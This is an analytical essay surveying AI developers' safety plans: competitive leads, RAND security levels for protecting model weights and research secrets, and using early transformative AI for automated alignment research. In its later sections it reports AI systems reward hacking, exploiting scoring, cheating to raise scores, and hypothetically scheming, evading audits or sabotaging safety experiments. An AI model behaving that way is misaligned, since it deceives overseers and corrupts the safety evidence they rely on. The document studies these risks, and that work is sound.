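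Either figure looks small for the task. Bowman says that by the end of this stage a company must have solved the core problems of alignment "fully, perfectly", or achieved a related goal that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. In his reply to Bowman, Greenblatt wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between transformative AI and wildly superhuman AI, which six months cannot supply. He therefore proposed using a great deal of AI labour to gain more time, by demonstrating risks to governments and by making agreements cheaper to enforce, for instance with better satellite monitoring of data centres. In the example, a convincing demonstration in March could be worth more than any alignment result in April if it persuaded the government to provide the one to three years of Plan B.

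The company could also work at half speed, doing about the same amount of safety research over 52 weeks instead of 26. Its staff would have twice as long to check each result, but the models they were checking would keep getting stronger, so the longer schedule makes sense only if the company's safeguards improve at least as fast.

### How far apart the developers are

In late 2026 no company appears to have a six-month lead. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. At 15 points a year, a two-point lead is about seven weeks. Anthropic was three points ahead on the software engineering part of the index, which is arguably closer to the work of AI research.

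The order has changed several times since. On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a rival scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 59 points. OpenAI and Anthropic had led that index for most of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. By mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini with 65 points, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. The two scores covered different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A week later, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had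 the two companies level at 174.

These two models also rank highest on the Epoch index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them on the institute's own tasks, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. The leads of 2026 are therefore leads before transformative AI, and nobody knows whether they will widen once one company's models start doing most of its research. Karnofsky hoped that a small lead could become a big, compounding one, because a company with better automated researchers would pull away from its rivals, at least until they had such researchers too.

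The Decoder reports that Epoch has counted 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The count is by model, so some changes may have been a company's new model replacing its own older one, in which case the company led for longer than either model did.

Converting points to weeks is also imprecise. Epoch AI estimates the average gap between open-weight and closed models at both eight points and four months, but at 15 points a year, eight points would take more than six months. If the whole field is now moving almost twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a two-point gap would equal less than four weeks of progress.

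Public scores also leave out unreleased models. A post on the Redwood Research blog argued that Anthropic's best internal models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do. One reader doubted this, because he found OpenAI's public models better at difficult technical work. A company could be months ahead internally without outsiders knowing, or it could wrongly believe that it is. The company in the example keeps four weeks in reserve in case it has overestimated its lead.

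The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine months, partly because US export controls have made advanced chips harder to obtain. It lists the best Chinese model at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points behind Fable 5.2.

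### When competitors are weeks behind

The example timetable does not fit a lead of seven weeks. Four weeks of testing and four in reserve already exceed the lead, leaving no time for research. If the company stops anyway, a competitor overtakes it in the eighth week with models that the careful company has not checked. Shlegeris writes in *Ten people on the inside* that when many companies deploy powerful AI at once, at least some will very probably be careless.

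Safety staff at such a company are in something like Plan D. Shlegeris imagines ten of them with little budget or influence. Their measures must be cheap, use little computing power and cause colleagues little trouble, or managers will undo them. Within those limits, they can gather evidence of risk, install some safeguards and do alignment research.

The leading companies could also pause together, and the time available would then depend on their lead over everyone outside the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this alone, because Google ranked first on one index in October. If Google and the other leading American developers joined them, the nearest competitors would be Chinese, and the average gap of seven months would give the group about as much time as Greenblatt allows for Plan C. The US government could impose the same pause, but on those figures the lead would provide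 less than the one to three years in Plan B unless the government also slowed the trailing companies or reached an agreement with China.

A joint pause might last somewhat longer than seven months. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese developers have made much of their progress through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), though several deny it. To the extent that distillation explains their progress, they would advance more slowly once the American companies stopped releasing better models, and the gap would close by less than a week for each week of the pause.

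## Protecting model weights and research secrets

A joint pause gains time only if the developers behind cannot steal the leaders' work. Anyone who copied the weights of the best American model would immediately close a seven-month gap. Nearly every list therefore includes security, but the lists differ on how strong it must be and by when.

### Five levels of attacker

Hobbhahn and Greenblatt both measure security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. The paper sorts attackers into five classes and describes the defences that should stop each one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scale and extends it to research secrets.

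| Level | Example attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
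| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on one of its top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

At SL3, the disgruntled employee has far less money than the criminal group but starts with access to the company's systems. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either needs a similar investment.

RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely" stop most attacks of its class, but an SL5 system as one that only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The leading cyber powers can each run SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, so a company with a valuable model should expect to be a target. They reserve SL5-class operations for a handful of targets, so whether a developer needs SL5 depends largely on how badly a state wants its model.

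RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Its scores for what each class of attacker can do are rounded averages of the experts' opinions. The levels also rest on expert judgment, and nobody has measured how often an SL4 system fails against a real intelligence agency.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so limiting outbound traffic can make them slow to steal. If the weights take up two terabytes and the company limits all traffic leaving the servers that hold them to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days of uninterrupted copying, during which the company could notice the theft. Most staff never need to read the weights, so a company can keep them on a few servers and let people use the model through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

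Weights are also valuable to a thief because running a model costs far less than training it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief needs only some computers and the model's general design, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

Research secrets have no such protection. Bowman notes that a finding about how to build better models often fits in a few sentences or paragraphs, so staff who leave the company will naturally remember it. Participants in a RAND workshop gave the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

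Researchers identified 44 ways to steal research secrets. Six of them, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of a former employee, were not on the earlier list of ways to steal model weights. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or in casual conversation. These experts also judged that even an SL1-class attacker could succeed through an exposed password, a badly configured system or a former employee.

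The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At SL2 the company does this informally, by telling only the teams that need to know. At SL3 it creates formal compartments with code names and bans personal devices from AI research. SL4 adds encryption between compartments, strict rules on foreign travel and canary traps, which are false details that the company plants to find out who leaked them. At SL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all the work happens at approved sites, and staff may have to live there. These rules obstruct AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

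Whether stolen weights or stolen training methods do more damage depends on the thief. Stolen weights give an attacker a working model at once, but the model becomes outdated. A stolen training method improves every model the attacker trains afterwards, if the attacker has the computers and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are 16 months out of date needs four times as much computing power to match the leader, unless it steals the newer methods. This matters most to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

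Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of methods with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using roughly a tenth of the computing power and money. They attribute this partly to better algorithms and do not allege theft. The savings are disputed. The $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covers its final training run but not earlier research, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

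### What each author asks for

In 2023 Karnofsky called the state of security "rough" and wrote that people worried about catastrophe from AI paid little attention to it. He thought a handful of very good security specialists could make a large difference. He disagreed with people who considered the problem hopeless, and thought companies could probably make it at least difficult and unreliable for a state to steal a finished model. Serious but imperfect measures delay theft and make it harder to steal weights undetected, which matters if governments are prepared to retaliate.

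Hobbhahn wanted SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. Besides theft, he included the threat that an attacker inside the company could retrain the model on the company's own computers without copying it. He recommended giving security teams new models about three months before public release so they could find and repair weaknesses, and guessed that this was not the norm.

Bowman uses Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are a different scale from RAND's despite the similar numbers. He asks for the ASL-3 standard when Anthropic first releases models with a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, and says it is not a huge departure from ordinary good practice. Early transformative AI will probably require ASL-4, which should stop everyone except the most sophisticated state attackers. ASL-5 requires the company to withstand those attackers too. Unlike Hobbhahn, he wants the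 company to be able to prove to third parties that it has met the ASL-3 and ASL-4 standards.

Bowman is less sure how much research secrets matter before transformative AI, but he expects them to become important afterwards and recommends that a company invest in protecting them early, "if only as practice".

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes four recommendations to developers, one of them on information security, that apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. That can happen before any model can do every remote job, the point at issue between Bowman and Greenblatt.

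### When a developer needs protection from the most capable states

In his reply to Bowman, Greenblatt argued that ASL-5 is too late for this protection. He said that if transformative AI is near, the most important thing to work on is having extreme security in place by the time AI substantially speeds up research.

1. AI that makes the people improving AI software more than five times as productive will probably exist before AI is broadly superhuman, and so while the best models are still at ASL-4.
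2. A state that stole such a model could speed up its own research in the same way, so the theft would be worth a top-priority operation.
3. Bowman's ASL-4 standard leaves out the most sophisticated state attackers, which makes it roughly equal to SL4.
4. The developer would therefore face SL5-class attackers with SL4 defences.

Bowman had already accepted the second step, writing that the weights of transformative AI would be "one of the most sought-after and geopolitically important resources in history". His definition of transformative AI also supports the first step, since a system that can replace any remote worker can replace AI researchers. Greenblatt thought such a system would speed up AI research more than tenfold.

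The two are closer than their labels suggest. Bowman lists the ASL-5 standard for weights as a goal of his second chapter, when models have begun to qualify as transformative but are still at ASL-4, so he does not plan to wait until models are broadly superhuman. But he does not say when in the chapter the company must meet the standard, and he expects the chapter to begin gradually and perhaps end abruptly. A company could follow his checklist and still spend months with a model that does most of its research and defences that a determined state could defeat, and Greenblatt's objection would hold for those months.

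The weakest part of Greenblatt's case is the assumption that AI labour will keep producing better software. He estimated a chance of perhaps 40% that this progress slows dramatically if transformative AI arrives soon. A slowdown would make a stolen model less valuable, though it would still be very useful for weapons research or cyberattacks. He argued that a company should prepare for the other 60% anyway, which makes sense because it can loosen excessive security later but cannot get stolen weights back.

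Greenblatt did not think SL5 would be enough for long either. He wanted still stronger security within about a year of AI speeding up research more than tenfold, and admitted that even this schedule might be unacceptably risky. Another commenter objected to his phrase "fully state-proof security", arguing that no such thing exists. Greenblatt replied that he meant defences with an 80–90% chance of holding for two years against a top-priority Chinese effort.

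By this test, developers in late 2026 have probably not reached the point where Greenblatt calls for SL5. His threshold is a fivefold gain in productivity, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. But a company could pass his threshold while its measured progress sped up much less than fivefold, because people who write code five times as fast do not produce better models five times as fast if they still have to wait for experiments to run.

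### What strong security costs

Bowman thinks ASL-4 is roughly the most Anthropic could do without heavily interfering with its research and products. ASL-5, with its air gaps, would go well beyond that. Greenblatt suspected that this interference explained the later deadline. He agreed that SL5 would be a large burden, especially if done in a hurry, but expected companies to be selling much less to the public by then anyway. Isolating the computers completely is conceptually simple, he wrote, but a company that did it could not offer the model to customers online. That would rule out the broad release Bowman wants.

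Strict security also uses up some of the lead it is meant to protect. If SL5 measures slowed a company's research by a quarter while a foreign rival continued at full speed, the company would lose three months of its lead each year. If a theft would erase a seven-month lead, the measures would save more time than they lose only if they reduced the yearly chance of theft by more than about 43 percentage points. This is a high bar, but it counts only time, and the lists call for security mainly because a thief could run the model without safeguards.

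The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed along similar lines. Some stressed the need for strong security and others stressed its costs, but neither group generally disputed the other's point. They differed over whether the benefit justified the costs for a particular company. Some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproof rooms were necessary, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential for defending against states.

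Some of the measures take years, however much a company spends. SL5 facilities need specialised construction and official approval, and companies may need government help to screen staff. In January 2025 Hobbhahn wrote that companies probably could not implement all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years, and advised them to choose the most important ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) provides a first set of requirements. Its web edition contains 43 controls, concentrating on the buildings, hardware and staff that companies must start planning for now, and gives 2028 or 2029 as the target for reaching SL5. If Hobbhahn is right that the first AI able to replace a top researcher will arrive in 2027, SL5 protection on that schedule would come a year or two later.

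*Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, discusses the difficulty of writing safety frameworks for the highest levels of security. If a safeguard takes three years to build, a company must either start building it based on a forecast, or stop development when a test gives a positive result and wait for the safeguard.

Part of the work could go faster. In August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed an SL5 data centre that companies could build at once with proven technology, using strict partitions and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. But the proposal covers facilities for running trained models, which the paper recommends for national security and emergency response. There the weights can stay in place while questions go in and answers come out. A research company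 changes its models every day, and its staff and AI agents need to look inside them. Greenblatt thought a competent company could reach SL5 without heavy government help if it made a big effort. He and Hobbhahn disagree less about engineering than it seems, since Greenblatt assumes a company willing to shut down its public service and Hobbhahn assumes one that will not accept more than three months' delay.

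### Where developers stand

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. By its own account, the company had reached the standard that Bowman considers close to ordinary good practice, one step below what he thinks early transformative AI will need.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that many frontier developers might already be taking the SL1 and SL2 measures for protecting research secrets, and that developers could probably start on the SL3 measures immediately. They did not audit any company. For now, an outsider would have trouble checking a developer's claim to have reached SL3, because RAND's benchmarks describe what experts expect at each level and are not a complete standard.

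Work on formal standards is under way. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, scheduled talks at a July 2026 workshop on AI data centre security about a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 requirements by Thiergart and colleagues, and a general framework from the government's own AI centre. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the more than 50 participants in Lisa Thiergart's group include decision-makers from AI companies. Their participation shows that the companies take the goal seriously, but it is little evidence of how far they have got.

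At least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked. RAND counted Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and arguably a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND called the leaks irreversible because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public.

Thefts of research methods are harder to count because a company may never learn of them. Copying an idea leaves the original in place, and a rival who uses it can claim to have discovered it independently. Greenblatt read Bowman's checklist as in effect assuming that competent attackers would eventually steal Anthropic's current secrets. He thought this was probably the right assumption for the company at the time, and found it frightening.

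## Using early transformative AI to do safety research

A developer that protects its best model from theft still has to decide how to use it. Most authors recommend making the first AI that can do research trustworthy enough to rely on, then having it solve the safety problems that people have not solved.

Using early transformative AI for safety research works only if the first system capable of research is not scheming and people can tell whether its safety work is right. Safety research also has to speed up about as much as research that makes AI more capable, and the developer needs time to apply the results before much stronger models arrive.

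### What each author wants from the first automated researchers

In Bowman's first chapter, people learn how to get useful research out of systems at or slightly above the level of human experts. He does not ask for perfect alignment here, because the company will not yet trust AI with its highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it led to a global catastrophe. In the second chapter, automated researchers help with the harder problem of aligning systems far more capable than themselves. He would accept a substitute for a complete solution, such as corrigibility, meaning an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. People still have to understand the research well enough to judge whether it is succeeding.

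Hobbhahn asks for less, because a company can meet his condition on scheming either by having a model that isn't scheming or by containing one that is. In his default scenario, the first research AI does a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the company uses the results to align or control the next model. He later wrote in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that simply telling an AI to do alignment research is a bad plan.

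Greenblatt goes furthest in handing over responsibility. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he describes a handoff in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. He lists what the AI needs first:

- It must not be scheming.
- It must pursue its developers' interests even on long, vague tasks whose results nobody can check.
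- It needs good judgment where feedback is poor, roughly at the level of the best human experts in safety research.

If the first AIs are good enough on these points, Greenblatt expects each generation to make the next one more trustworthy, so the starting point need not be perfect. He is fairly confident that something like this self-correcting process exists, but unsure how hard it is to enter. He would hand over to AIs that are just slightly more capable than the handoff requires, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to control. He calls a rushed handoff hugely risky and would much rather have more time.

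OpenAI had promised a version of this step before Bowman or Hobbhahn wrote. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run many copies of it with vast amounts of computing power. It was pledged 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

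The team broke up too early to test whether AI can do alignment research. Its breakup is better evidence for a practical requirement that Bowman and Hobbhahn mostly take for granted. Automated safety researchers run on the same chips as a company's products and capabilities research, so managers have to keep choosing safety over uses that make money sooner.

### The charge that the middle step is blank

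Zvi Mowshowitz read Bowman's checklist as a plan to do the job properly, solve alignment and enjoy the results, with no explanation of how to solve alignment. He also doubted that safeguards would hold against a sufficiently capable AI that the company wanted to put to real use. Even so, he thought a company would be in a far better position if it carried out the plan than if it did not.

One reader replied that the joke had worn thin because researchers had already built early versions of the missing step. He cited a language model that found better training algorithms and an AI agent that ran interpretability experiments. A sceptic answered that these demonstrations did not address the real disagreement. People who doubt automated alignment can accept that early tools will work on early models, but they doubt that the same methods will work on much more capable systems. Some compare the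 strategy to sending one Godzilla to fight another.

Mowshowitz's criticism accurately describes the checklist, which contains no method. But a company could fill part of that gap without a theory of alignment if it could recognise a misaligned model and try again.

### Catching a misaligned researcher before relying on it

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes using early transformative AI to do safety research. The title refers to the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutters. Anthropic thought it unlikely that anyone would soon be able to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment would succeed, so it focused on catching failures.

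1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless with present methods.
2. Several times during training they audit it with many methods at once, such as studying its internal workings and questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant.
3. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, perhaps in the training logs or in badly labelled data.
4. They return to a point before the problem arose, change the training and try again.
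5. Once a model passes, they release it gradually and keep watching. A new warning sign sends them back to step 3.

If the same failure keeps returning, the company changes its plans and explains as well as it can why alignment looks unachievable. Anthropic had already used a limited version of the method on Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions of the model, found reward hacking on coding tasks, and partly reduced the reward hacking by adjusting the training.

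The case for the proposal is that a scheming model would have to pass every check. It would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal workings, and tell real opportunities from many staged ones. Anthropic thought about six well-built checks would be enough for a model roughly as capable as a human expert.

Using several checks helps more when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of six checks catches 60% of misaligned models. If their failures are independent, about 0.4% of misaligned models pass all six. If the same trick defeats all six, 40% pass, and the last five checks add nothing.

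Anthropic acknowledged a further problem with repeated attempts. A company that keeps retraining until a model passes is also selecting for models that can evade the checks. Suppose the six independent checks above never fail a good model. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, the chance that the one that finally passes is misaligned is about 0.4%. If 99% of attempts do, the chance is about 29% with the same checks. The result therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. The calculation also leaves out any learning by the developer, who is supposed to fix the cause of each failure before retraining.

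Anthropic defended its optimism by saying that, up to 2025, it had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing could not have caught, but that record would not include a model that had successfully hidden its aims. Greenblatt, replying to Bowman in 2024, guessed that with only token effort there was perhaps a 30% chance of severe misalignment in AIs not much smarter than people.

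A company can test the checks by asking colleagues who know all of them to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes. If they succeed, the checks are inadequate. Failure is only weak evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many ways that they did not try. Anthropic also accepted that the method would probably stop working for systems much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. It hoped that by then the human-level systems that had passed the checks would be doing much of the safety research.

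### Judging work that people find hard to check

An AI researcher with no intention to deceive could still produce bad safety research, because reward hacking can lead it to make convincing arguments that are wrong.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily judge. In one approach, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that the judge can recognize a flaw someone points out more easily than find it unaided. In another, a model trained as a critic marks suspicious passages in a long piece of code. Bowman considered scalable oversight the central part of aligning early transformative AI, especially for agents working on complex, open-ended tasks. He named reward hacking and the limits of human attention as main obstacles, along with scheming, which he considered less urgent in 2024.

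In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A mathematician can check a proof line by line whoever wrote it, while a patient who cannot check a diagnosis relies on the doctor's training and record. Most real evaluation mixes the two approaches. A developer cannot safely run the decisive test of whether a training method will keep a superhuman model honest, so it has to rely on its trust in the researcher. If the researcher is an AI, the developer again has to ask whether that AI is trustworthy.

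*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives four reasons why errors may be a bigger problem in AI-made safety research than in human research. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving the ones they are least likely to catch. AI errors may not look like human errors. The AIs' arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. The AIs doing the research also share weights, data and training, so many of them may make the same mistake.

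Shared mistakes matter most when a company combines many results into one judgment that a model is safe. Suppose it relies on three studies, each with a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If the studies are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If copies of one model carried out all three and share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as one in ten. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that a company that misjudges how correlated the errors are can reach a wrong conclusion even if each piece of evidence is correct.

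The volume of automated work also makes it harder to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, where each automated run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions. Models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and the researchers could not easily predict when.

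*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) proposes a rule for developers to address this problem. Its proposals came from a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government, and its co-authors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and Redwood Research. The paper ties its four recommendations to two thresholds.

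A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. It has reached this point if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems and why it believes they are safe. They should not let AI systems assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. Agents could sabotage the work, for example by falsifying the results of a safety experiment or planting harmful material in training data. The company should also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for purposes nobody approved.

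The second threshold is more demanding, and the authors accept that AI may never reach it. Agents would have to be able to improve quickly, for example within a year, until they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, developers should promptly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic new risks and be able to stop outsiders and their own AI systems from taking critical software. The authors intend the thresholds to aid discussion, not to trigger binding duties. They estimate that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

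The rule that staff must understand the safety-critical parts of the research conflicts with the scale of Hobbhahn's scenario. If AI produced a century of safety research in a year, staff would have to absorb those parts about a hundred times faster than people would have produced them. The company would have to narrow what counts as safety-critical, accept a slower pace or trust the AI with part of the checking.

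### What automated researchers could do in 2026

Experiments in 2026 gave good results where a program could score the work. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported on agents working on scalable oversight. They looked for better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical on problems with a gradable outcome, but the agents also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

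In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the largest of these studies, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

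The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If training raised a model from 40% to 70%, the method closed half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of about 32%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

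For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical safety work each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on the seven failures the researchers covered. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

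Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted a single idea and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The target models in the main experiment were also small, with about two to seven billion weights, though a separate run reduced all ten failures together in two much larger models.

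The study is weaker evidence against sceptics of automated alignment than it looks from the numbers, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that other people had already defined and built tests for. When the agents had only one test to optimise, their methods did not generalise.

Results on open-ended research were much poorer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and access to the web. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, and the graders rejected both without hesitation.

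The agents had ideas close to those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They consulted automated reviewers through dozens of revisions. The reviewers never accepted either paper and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

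Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures. The evidence is still thin. It covers two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both companies have also released stronger models since. Hobbhahn had expected that AI in 2026 would "sometimes" do research good enough for a top conference. Two failures do not refute that forecast, but they are evidence against relying on such a system for unsupervised safety work this year.

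Earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know their origin. In 2025, three papers written by one system were submitted to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

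The companies' own measures are more favourable but harder to check. In July, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page report on the model leaves this out. OpenAI's October success rates cover tasks of up to eight hours, much less time than a conference paper takes. METR's estimate for Anthropic measures the growth of benchmark scores, so it tracks capabilities research.

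### Whether safety research keeps pace

Safety research is easiest to automate where it most resembles capabilities research. Carlsmith ranks research by the quality of its feedback. Work that improves a metric is easiest to hand to AI, ordinary experimental science is harder, and conceptual work, which relies mainly on thinking, is hardest. Much of capabilities research consists of improving metrics. Some safety research does too, as the August experiment showed, but safety researchers also have to decide which metrics are worth improving. After its April experiment, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing good tests.

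A modest difference in how much AI speeds up capabilities and safety research could use up a company's lead. Suppose each new generation of models needs a year of capabilities research and a year of safety research at human speed, done in parallel. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and safety research three times faster, the next model is ready after about five weeks and the safety work after four months. A company that waits for the safety work loses 2.8 months per generation, or more than eight months over three generations, which is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models.

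Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that poor feedback also slows the automation of capabilities research and most other valuable work, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues' results give this some support, since bad judgment about what counts as a finding would hurt a capabilities project too. Greenblatt adds that making AIs safe to defer to probably benefits more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities research does. If so, safety would gain ground as AI workers became plentiful while chips stayed scarce. But he allows that this work might take ten times as much effort as capabilities research.

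Pressure for speed could also weaken the checks. Bowman expected companies to keep models away from their infrastructure, but Greenblatt thought companies that did so would lose a massive speed-up and would probably find that unacceptable. He wanted them to prepare to use AI safely in those areas, and recommended control as a way to do it.

### Time to use the results

At Hobbhahn's rate of a century of research per year, even the three-month delay that his imagined company would accept would yield 25 years' worth of safety work. A developer could still fail to use that work, because staff would have to read the results, decide which to believe, retrain the next model and test it.

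Greenblatt estimates that most of the time needed comes before the handoff, which he thinks would take people at least a few months to make reasonably safe. If they did this well, he thinks the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks afterwards with only about a month's lead over competitors. Because the human work beforehand takes months either way, he sees little point in waiting for a more capable system that could work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times. The AIs could also gain time by sharing alignment methods with rival developers.

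Whether a company puts safety research first matters as much as how long its lead is. Bowman's second chapter, the period in which people can still supervise the research, could end abruptly if AI began improving itself fast enough. A company that spent its first months with early transformative AI on products, intending to turn to safety once the model improved, could find that this period was already over. Greenblatt similarly worries that developers will put off preparing for a handoff because it sounds frightening, while they keep making their models more capable.

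### What success would leave unsettled

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, thought Bowman's checklist had gaps that would remain even if the automated researchers succeeded. Besides competition between developers, he raised two problems. Bowman defined alignment as developers being able to steer their systems, and Dai asked why anyone should expect developers, or governments that can coerce them, to steer well, since power or persuasion might corrupt them and they might not be benevolent to begin with. He also saw nothing in the checklist about making AI better at philosophy, although he thought people would soon face questions that demanded unprecedented wisdom. Another commenter distinguished an AI that follows instructions from one that does good things, and wanted the checklist to include at least a placeholder for the second.

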